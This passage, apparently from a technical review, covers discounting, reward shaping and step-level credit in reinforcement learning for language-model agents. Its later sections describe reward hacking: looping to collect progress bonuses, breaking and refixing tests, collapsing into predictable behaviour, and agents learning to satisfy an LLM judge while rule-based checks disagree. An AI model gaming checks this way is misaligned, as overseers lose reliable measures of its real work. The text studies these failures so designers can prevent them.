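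Discounting also made attempts shorter. The discounted agents used 9% fewer turns than GRPO's agents with the 4B model and 20% fewer with the 9B model, while the undiscounted agents used about as many as GRPO's. The next table divides the tasks by difficulty, based on how often GRPO's agents completed them. Each cell gives the average number of turns and the success rate.

| Model and γ | Easy | Medium | Hard |
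|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, γ = 1 | 18.4 turns, 93.3% | 23.9 turns, 73.8% | 33.7 turns, 20.2% |
| 4B, γ = 0.95 | 15.5 turns, 92.6% | 20.2 turns, 69.0% | 29.3 turns, 17.9% |
| 9B, γ = 1 | 16.4 turns, 95.2% | 21.5 turns, 78.7% | 31.2 turns, 19.4% |
| 9B, γ = 0.95 | 14.0 turns, 88.6% | 18.0 turns, 64.8% | 24.1 turns, 9.8% |

Ma, Zhu and colleagues conclude that discounting removes steps that medium and hard tasks need, but barely lowers scores on easy tasks. The 4B model's results fit that conclusion well. But the 9B model lost 6.6 points even on easy tasks, though it lost twice as much on medium ones and about half of its successes on hard ones.

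These figures can also be used to check roughly whether the rank reversal occurs with real agents. Suppose an evaluator discounts each success at γ = 0.95 and assumes it took the average number of turns. The 4B agent trained with discounting would then score higher at every level of difficulty (0.42 to 0.36, 0.24 to 0.22, and 0.040 to 0.036), although it completed fewer tasks at every level. With the 9B model, the agent trained with discounting would lead only on easy tasks. An evaluator who used the training discount as a test score could therefore have missed that training with discounting reduced the number of tasks completed.

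### The tax on earlier turns

The team's explanation rests on a short proof. Suppose the agent inserts an extra turn that leaves the environment unchanged, such as looking something up. Every later reward now arrives one turn later and gets one more factor of γ. If D is the discounted value, seen from some earlier turn, of everything the agent earns after the inserted turn, that earlier turn's return falls from its old value by

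D − γD = (1 − γ) × D

In the alarm task, an extra lookup after turn 1 lowers the first turn's return from 1.27 to 1.20 at γ = 0.95, but leaves it at 1.50 at γ = 1. At γ = 0.95, each extra turn reduces the remaining return by 5%, so ten extra turns reduce it by 40%.

Discounting reduces the credit by the same amount whether the lookup was useful or pointless. A useful lookup can still make up for this by raising the chance of success, but the increase has to be large. If ten turns of careful checking raise the chance of success from 60% to 90%, the discounted value of success still falls from 0.60 to about 0.54 (0.90 × 0.95¹⁰). The turn-level credit therefore discourages checks that would have prevented three-quarters of the failures. ProCredit's advantage for the whole attempt isn't discounted, so that part of the training signal encourages the same checks.

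Ma, Zhu and colleagues checked for this penalty on longer attempts in training groups where every attempt succeeded. At γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest average turn-level credit in 92% to 94% of these groups. When they recalculated credit for the same attempts at γ = 1, that fell to between 5% and 16%. With eight attempts per group, the figure would be about 12.5% if length had no effect. The undiscounted rule may therefore slightly favor longer attempts, although it didn't make the trained agents noticeably slower than those trained with GRPO.

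Rewarding speed can lower scores even when the discount applies only to tasks on which every attempt succeeds. When the team tried this, the 4B model did as well as without discounting, but the 9B and 35B models each scored more than 4 points lower. One possible reason is that an agent rewarded for speed on tasks it has mastered also rushes through harder ones.

The experiment tested only one discount factor below 1, γ = 0.95. A typical hard task took about 30 turns, and a reward 30 turns away keeps 21% of its weight at γ = 0.95 but 74% at γ = 0.99. The results are therefore good evidence against γ = 0.95 on tasks of this length, but much weaker evidence against a milder discount.

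### Why BEACON gained from decay

BEACON did best with γ = 0.95, but this conflicts less with ProCredit's result than it seems to. When Wang, Yan and colleagues set γ to 1, their formula in effect also switched off BEACON's segment credit. ProCredit keeps its turn-level credit at γ = 1, so its comparison better isolates the effect of discounting.

The formulas also apply the discount over different distances. BEACON's decay restarts at every milestone, and its outcome reward has no discount. An extra lookup on the way to the third milestone lowers credit within that segment but doesn't affect the steps before the second milestone. In discounted ProCredit, the same lookup lowers the credit for every earlier turn of the attempt, including credit from the outcome reward. BEACON's final credit was also fairly even. On average, the advantages of its milestone actions were 0.84 times as large as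 those of other actions, compared with 2.36 times for GiGPO.

The effect of discounting may also depend on the task. In ALFWorld's simulated households, an extra step is often a detour, and Wang, Yan and colleagues show a successful attempt in which BEACON gave an unnecessary detour an advantage of −1.10. In AppWorld, an agent often has to look things up before it can act correctly, so taking fewer turns can leave it with less information. GEM's number-guessing game is more like ALFWorld, because the faster strategy was also the better one, and play was better with a lower γ.

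These explanations are inferences from the formulas and the tasks. The studies also used different models, and BEACON's results come from one training run per setting. A direct test would be to train ProCredit on AppWorld with a discount that restarts whenever the agent passes a check. If the losses disappeared, the likely cause would be the distance over which credit decays; otherwise, the nature of the tasks would be a better explanation.

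### The case for a short horizon

There is a good theoretical reason to train with a lower γ than the task calls for. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish two discount factors in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. The evaluation factor is part of the problem and stays fixed, while the designer may lower the planning factor. Their agent estimates from data how its environment behaves, then chooses the policy (a rule that gives an action for every state) that looks best in that estimate.

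With little data, some policies look good only by accident. Lowering the planning factor γ reduces the number of policies that could come out best. At γ = 0, only the policy that always takes the largest immediate reward can (assuming no ties). The number grows as γ rises, and in a problem with ten states and two actions it eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 policies.

The gain has a price, which Jiang and colleagues bound from above. Even with a perfect estimate of the environment, planning at γ for a task with evaluation factor γ_eval can lose up to

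R_max × (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ))

where R_max is the largest reward for one step. With factors of 0.99 and 0.95, this comes to 80 R_max, when the highest possible return is 100 R_max. A second term covers errors in the estimated environment. It grows with γ and shrinks as data accumulate, so the best planning factor usually lies somewhere in between and rises with the amount of data. The team found this pattern in 1,000 randomly generated problems, training on between 5 and 50 short trajectories. They scored every policy at γ = 0.99, so their result supports lowering γ for training but gives no reason to lower it in the final score.

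Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the benefit another way. For several forms of temporal-difference learning, they prove that lowering γ has the same effect as keeping the original γ_eval, rescaling the rewards and the learning rate, and adding a penalty on large value estimates. In the basic method, the penalty is λ × V(s)², with

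λ = (γ_eval − γ) / (2γ)

Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 gives a penalty of λ = 0.021. The penalty pulls estimates toward 0, which limits the harm from any that are too high by chance. In experiments on a small grid, it helped most when data were scarce, when they covered the states evenly, and when the agent moved slowly across the grid. A standard penalty on the estimates, with γ unchanged, gave similar gains, so a designer can often get the benefit without shortening the horizon.

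Much of this may not carry over to language-model agents. GRPO and ProCredit calculate credit from observed results and learn no value estimates that a penalty could stabilize. Agents working on software also rarely return to exactly the same state, so their coverage of states is far from even.

### When discounting changes the best policy

The opposing theory concerns whether a discounted optimum is still the policy the designer wants. Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete dynamic programming*, studied undiscounted problems as the limit of discounted ones. The chapter *Blackwell Optimality* states the theorem named after him. If a problem has finitely many states and actions, some policy is optimal for every discount factor between a threshold below 1 and 1. Discounting can therefore change which policy is best only when the discount factor is below that threshold.

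*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) includes a two-way choice that shows why the threshold is hard to guess. The agent can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 five steps later. The two are worth the same when 2γ⁵ = 1, or γ ≈ 0.87. The break-even point would be 0.986 with a delay of 50 steps and 0.997 with a delay of 200. The designer therefore has to know how long actions take to produce rewards, and Naik and colleagues point out that nobody usually knows this before training.

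Discounting can even make abandoning the task optimal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives the example of a row of six positions with the goal at the far end. The five steps to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or 15 in total, while staying at the start costs 1 per step forever. Without discounting, going to the goal has the lower total cost. With discounting, the total cost of staying is only 1/(1 − γ), and never leaving is the optimal policy for any γ between 0 and about 0.916.

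Naik and colleagues focus on continuing tasks, which have no natural end, such as controlling the temperature in a data center. Ranking policies on these tasks by their discounted return from the starting state gives too much weight to early rewards. If the discounted return is instead averaged over all the states the agent visits, the discount no longer affects the ranking. Each reward counts once at full weight, once at γ, once at γ² and so on, so every reward gets the same total weight, 1/(1 − γ). Naik and colleagues therefore recommend maximizing average reward per step. For tasks that end, they call the plain sum of rewards the natural objective.

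Language-model training mostly follows that advice. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1 and that researchers rarely try other values. The survey suggests that a lower γ might be a simple way to discourage overlong answers. ProCredit's results are a reason for caution about doing this with agents, at least at γ = 0.95.

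### Ord's half-life for AI agents

An agent that keeps going may also fail along the way, and one model of that risk has the same shape as a discount. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, analyzed 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, for which the research organization METR had measured how long people take. He found that the results roughly fit a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failure for every minute of work a person would need. If h is the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length t is

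S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. The best agent in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a half-life of 59 minutes, which would correspond to a γ of 0.988 per minute.

Using that number as a discount factor for steps would be a mistake, because Ord measures length in human working time. For an agent that takes two steps per human minute, 0.988 per minute becomes 0.994 per step, and for one that takes a step every five minutes it becomes 0.943. In the three-check example, the first value would put B ahead and the second would put A ahead.

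Using the half-life in a score would also count the same failures twice. The agent succeeds on half of 59-minute tasks, so its ordinary success rate on them is already 0.5. If the evaluator multiplies each success by another 0.5 for the risk of failing, the agent scores 0.25. Similarly, in training, the value of a state without discounting (γ = 1) already includes the chance that the agent fails later.

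Ord himself has since given up the constant hazard. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

A k of 1 gives a constant hazard, and a k below 1 gives one that falls as the task goes on. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6. An agent with that k would succeed on 35% of tasks twice as long as its half-success length, compared with 25% under a constant hazard, so no constant γ can match its success rates across task lengths.

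Whether the hazard declines is disputed. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that a curve across different tasks can't show what happens within one task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half 300 minutes. The average success rate is 56% on one-hour tasks and 41% on two-hour tasks, where a constant hazard across all tasks would give 31% (56% squared). The hazard seems to decline, even though it is constant within each task, because most of the long tasks that agents finish are those with the 300-minute half-life.

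Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. In Zhao's model, if the hazard within each task is constant, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. In the example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 41% of the time, which matches the success rate on the two-hour task. If the hazard declines, the matching task is more than twice as long, and if it rises, the matching task is less than twice as long.

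Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a declining hazard. For the five strongest models in the first release, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard. In the second release, the result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated how long they would take. The test assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. If long tasks are instead harder than we would expect from their human times, the data would look the same as if the hazard were rising. Telling these explanations apart would require running agents on the same task at several lengths.

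## Whether step rewards can be collected without doing the task

If an agent can earn step-level rewards without finishing its task, training may teach it to do so. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe an early case in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal, and at first they rewarded it for moving toward the goal but didn't penalize it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters. It earned rewards on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

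Most of the evidence on this problem comes from training, but evaluation scores become vulnerable too when people optimize agents against them.

### When a loop is worth more than the task

A software agent could learn the same trick. Suppose the designer of the bug-repair task gives the agent 0.1 whenever a failing test starts to pass. The agent can fix the test, break it and fix it again, earning 0.1 every two steps. If the first bonus comes immediately and γ = 0.95, the loop is worth

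0.1 × (1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.95²) = 1.03

Discounted at 0.95 per step, a completion reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The agent can earn more by never finishing and instead repeating a loop that earns a bonus every two steps. A step limit helps only if it is short, because the discounted bonuses add up to more than 0.60 by the ninth one, 16 steps after the first.

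Changing the discount factor doesn't help either. Finishing is worth more than looping forever only if γ¹⁰ × (1 − γ²) is greater than 0.1, and that expression never exceeds 0.067. The designer could instead reduce the bonus, but a bonus small enough for a short task can be too large for a long one. At γ = 0.95, the bonus must be below 0.058 for finishing to be the better choice if completion is 10 steps away, and below 0.0075 if it is 50 steps away.

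### The reward-shaping theorem

A better solution is to penalize the agent for losing progress. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a row of positions leading to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step toward the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent can go back and forth forever, gaining 1 each time. If a step back also carries a penalty of 3, going forward and back gives a total of −2, the same as without the bonus.

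Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows what these rewards add up to over an attempt of N steps. The first step contributes γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0). The second contributes γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1), which cancels the first step's γΦ(s_1). The cancellation continues to the end of the attempt, leaving

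total extra reward = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

The agent can't influence Φ(s_0), the potential of the starting state, because that state comes before its first action. If the potential of the final state is 0, the extra rewards change the return of every attempt from that start by the same amount, so the ranking of the attempts and the best policy stay the same.

For the test that the agent keeps breaking, let the potential be 0.1 when the test passes and 0 when it fails. Fixing the test gives a reward of 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. Breaking it one step later gives −0.1, which discounts to −0.095, so the agent earns 0 from the loop. If the designer uses the plain difference in potential, without γ, the agent still earns 0.005 from each loop. ProCredit's progress reward is a plain difference, so it cancels around a loop at γ = 1 but not at γ = 0.95.

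The theorem also holds for individual actions. The extra rewards lower the expected return of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the differences between actions don't change. Klassen points out that this is true under any policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. The ideal potential would be the value of each state under the best policy, because the agent could then tell after a single step whether an action was a mistake. A process reward model that estimates changes in the chance of success approximates the rewards this potential would give, though usually for the current agent instead of the best one.

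Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the original rewards, apart from rescaling them, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who knows more about the environment may still be able to make such a change safely.

### Where an attempt ends

The theorem requires the potential to depend on the state. Without discounting, it also requires every policy to eventually reach a final state where no more rewards are available. Finally, the potential must be 0 wherever an attempt stops, which is the condition designers can most easily overlook.

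Grześ illustrates this with an agent that can end its attempt in either of two states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With γ = 0.95 and a starting potential of 0, the agent gets 950 for the first and 109.5 for the second, so it chooses the first even though that state's actual reward is 0. It would make the same choice at any γ above about 0.10. Setting both final potentials to 0 fixes this. The potential also has to be 0 when an agent runs out of steps, because the state it is in at that point is its final state.

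This condition is also why the theorem can't turn a partial score into a valid measure of ability. Suppose the potential in the bug repair is the share of four checkpoints reached, with γ = 1. An agent that reaches three checkpoints earns 0.75 along the way. If it stops without a repair, its potential falls to 0 and it loses the 0.75, so its total is 0, the same as for an agent that listed the files and gave up. To tell these agents apart, an evaluator has to leave out the final deduction, but then the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

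In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent receiving the extra rewards makes the same learning updates as one that receives none but starts with the potentials as its initial value estimates. The potentials are therefore a first guess that can speed up learning, and they don't measure how well the finished agent performs.

### Paying for net progress

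Two recent training methods prevent loops but let failed attempts keep their partial credit. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, published in November, trained agents that examine a series of images and have to store what they find before each image disappears. The designers divide each task into subgoals, some of which depend on others. A subgoal counts only if the agent has valid evidence for it and has met all its prerequisites. If Φ_t is the share of subgoals that count after step t, the reward is essentially

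r_t = Φ_t − Φ_(t−1) − e_t/n

where n is the number of subgoals and e_t is 1 if the agent made an error and 0 otherwise. The full method also gives some credit for retrieving the right stored records. An agent that loses a subgoal and regains it earns no net progress, and still pays for any errors it made in the process.

Chen and colleagues compared the net-progress reward with a cumulative reward, which gives the agent Φ_t at every step. Suppose a task has five equal subgoals, the last of which is the final answer, and a limit of 20 steps. Under the cumulative reward, if an agent meets four subgoals on the first step and then waits, it collects 20 × 0.8 = 16. If another agent meets one subgoal every four steps, and so finishes on the last step, it collects only 9. Under the net-progress reward, the agent that waits gets 0.8 and the agent that finishes gets 1.

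The difference also appeared in training. A 3B model fully completed 25.8% of 500 test tasks after training with net progress, compared with 22.6% after training with the cumulative reward. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 1.0 to 5.6 percentage points. The model completed 23.8% after training without any progress reward, so the cumulative reward may have been worse than none, although that gap is small enough to be due to chance.

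The larger 7B model gained more from the subgoal reward. With the same method of updating individual actions, it completed 60.0% of 200 tasks with that reward and 53.5% with a reward for the final answer alone.

### Credit for skipped points

Rewarding only net progress keeps an agent from earning points by going in loops, but it can still reward following the designer's route over finding a better one. Suppose each of four checkpoints in the bug repair is worth one point. An agent that goes straight to a correct repair might reach only the last checkpoint and earn 1 point, while an agent that reaches the first three but never fixes the bug earns 3.

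*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, September 2026) addresses this by crediting skipped points. Its method lists the intermediate results in a reference solution to each problem as points, and records which depend on which. A point counts as reached if the model reaches it directly or has reached every point that depends on it. Reaching the final answer therefore earns all the points, so the agent with the direct repair would get 4. The reward for each part of an attempt is the increase in the number of points reached.

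The team tested the method on generated mathematics problems of different lengths. The table shows success rates for a 1.7B model after the same amount of training.

| Problem length | Outcome reward only | Progressive point matching |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 68.4% | 65.2% |
| 16 | 8.4% | 41.5% |
| 24 | 9.1% | 19.1% |

The method helped when the outcome reward alone produced little learning, but not on the shortest problems. Results on real competition problems were mixed. In a separate experiment, the model trained with point matching solved 37.9% of problems from one contest, compared with 35.4% for GRPO, but on another contest it solved 53.5%, compared with 56.0% for GRPO.

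Fu and colleagues prove that their reward and the outcome reward have the same best policies if some policy reaches the goal with probability 1. The assumption matters because, unlike in the shaping theorem, failed attempts keep their points. Suppose a task has four points. A model that always earns three but never finishes averages 3, while one that finishes 70% of the time and otherwise earns none averages 2.8, so training would favor the model that never finishes. Chen and colleagues' reward has the same weakness.

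The assumption also fails if attempts are too short to finish, because the model can then earn rewards only for partial progress. This helped in one experiment on very hard problems. A model trained with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, within which the original model never succeeded, did better in tests at 16,000 tokens than a model trained with a limit of 8,000. Fu and colleagues think the 8,000-token model learned to guess an answer early, while the 4,000-token model had nothing to gain from guessing.

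Points that a model can never lose suit mathematics, where a proved lemma stays proved. They suit software less well, because an agent can fix a function, break it again ten steps later, and still keep the points. A reward based on net progress would at least deduct points when the function breaks.

### The dark room

Even a tiny reward that sums to zero around a loop can ruin training. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) had agents predict a few features of their next observation, such as their location and whether any objects would be visible. A program compared each prediction with the actual observation. At step t, the agent received a reward of 0.1 × (Φ_t − Φ_(t−1)), where Φ_t is the accuracy of the prediction at that step. These rewards could total at most 0.1 per attempt, compared with 10 for completing one of ALFWorld's household tasks.

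With standard GRPO, agents using models of three sizes nonetheless learned to predict almost perfectly and stopped completing tasks. The title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens.

The cause was the way GRPO standardizes rewards. When all the attempts in a group fail, they differ mainly in their small prediction rewards. Suppose four failed attempts earn 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. GRPO subtracts the mean of 0.05 and divides by the standard deviation of about 0.022, which gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Making the prediction reward ten times smaller shrinks both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation tenfold, so the advantages don't change. In Wang's experiments, reducing the reward tenfold didn't prevent the collapse.

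The agent therefore learns from these groups to be predictable, so it succeeds less often and produces more groups in which every attempt fails. The table shows the 4B model's success rate on ALFWorld near the end of training.

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO without the prediction reward | 49.5% |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, ignoring groups where all attempts fail | 39.6% |
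| Prediction reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| Neither the prediction reward nor the division | 52.6% |

Most of these figures come from a single training run, so differences of a few points mean little. But the collapse occurred in all eleven runs that combined the prediction reward with the usual standardization, including runs on WebShop, which is strong evidence against using the two together. Without the division, the prediction reward neither helped nor hurt.

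The shaping theorem doesn't cover this case, even though the reward is a difference between two values of Φ. A valid potential depends only on the state of the environment, but here Φ also depended on the agent's predictions, so the agent could raise it by staying where little changed. The theorem also compares expected returns, and doesn't cover a training method that rescales rewards within each group.

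GRPO can amplify rewards for real progress in the same way, but those rewards are at least for meeting subgoals. The amplification makes it more important that the checks are hard to pass without meeting the subgoals. Reducing the weight of a bad check may not help, since GRPO's standardization can cancel the reduction.

### Learning to please a judge

Agents can also learn to exploit a language model that judges their attempts. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate a web browser, presentation software and an operating system. They used a judge's verdict as the reward and independently scored the same attempts with the benchmark's own rule-based checks. If an agent learns to satisfy the judge without doing more of the work, its pass rate rises faster under the judge than under the rules.

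The table shows the changes over 75 training steps for three judges. All figures are percentage points, averaged over the three types of task.

| Judge used as the reward | Rise in the judge's pass rate | Rise in the rules' pass rate | Judge minus rules at the start | Judge minus rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
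| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

CUAJudge was stricter than the rules at the start of training and much more lenient than them by the end, although the judge hadn't changed. The agent had learned to produce attempts that CUAJudge accepted and the rules rejected. Some of those attempts may have been correct, because the rules are sometimes wrong. In a separate set of 71 cases where another judge disagreed with the rules, a human reviewer agreed with the judge in 48. But errors in the rules would have to become much more common during training to explain a 25-point shift.

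CUAJudge rates whole attempts, so its failure is not a direct case of an agent exploiting step scores. SeekJudge's reward does include step scores, averaged over each attempt. Its pass rate also rose faster than the rules' pass rate, but by only 4.2 points. Wan and colleagues developed SeekJudge, so an independent comparison would be useful. They also tried rewarding each step with its own score in addition to the existing reward, but this brought no consistent improvement.

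### When an evaluation score becomes a target

A partial score is most trustworthy when nobody has optimized agents against it. An agent trained only on final results has no reason to break a test and fix it again, so a checkpoint score is likely to reflect how far the agent got. The score can still give too little credit for unusual approaches or too much for easy checks, but the agent hasn't learned to exploit those faults.

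Training on the score removes this protection. CUAJudge's results show that validating a judge before training isn't enough. Someone who compared CUAJudge with the rules at that point would have concluded that it was slightly too strict. An evaluator therefore has to check a score again on agents optimized against it, using a measure not used in their training.

Choosing among finished agents is a weaker form of optimization, but it also inflates scores. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions of an agent, and each version's average score has a standard error of 0.04. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best-scoring version will on average score about 0.07 above its true level. Testing the chosen version again on new tasks removes this bias, but a version that is good at collecting easy points will keep that advantage because it will collect them on the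 new tasks too.

A public leaderboard repeats this selection across many developers, who can also read the scoring rules and adjust their agents to them. The evaluator can block some tricks by keeping some checks hidden and by scoring only the final state, so that an agent can't earn points for the same checkpoint twice. Tracking the completion rate alongside the partial score also helps. If partial scores rise from one version to the next while completion stays flat, the agents may be exploiting the checks, or they may be making real progress on tasks that are still too hard to finish. Reading a sample of the attempts is the most direct way to tell which.
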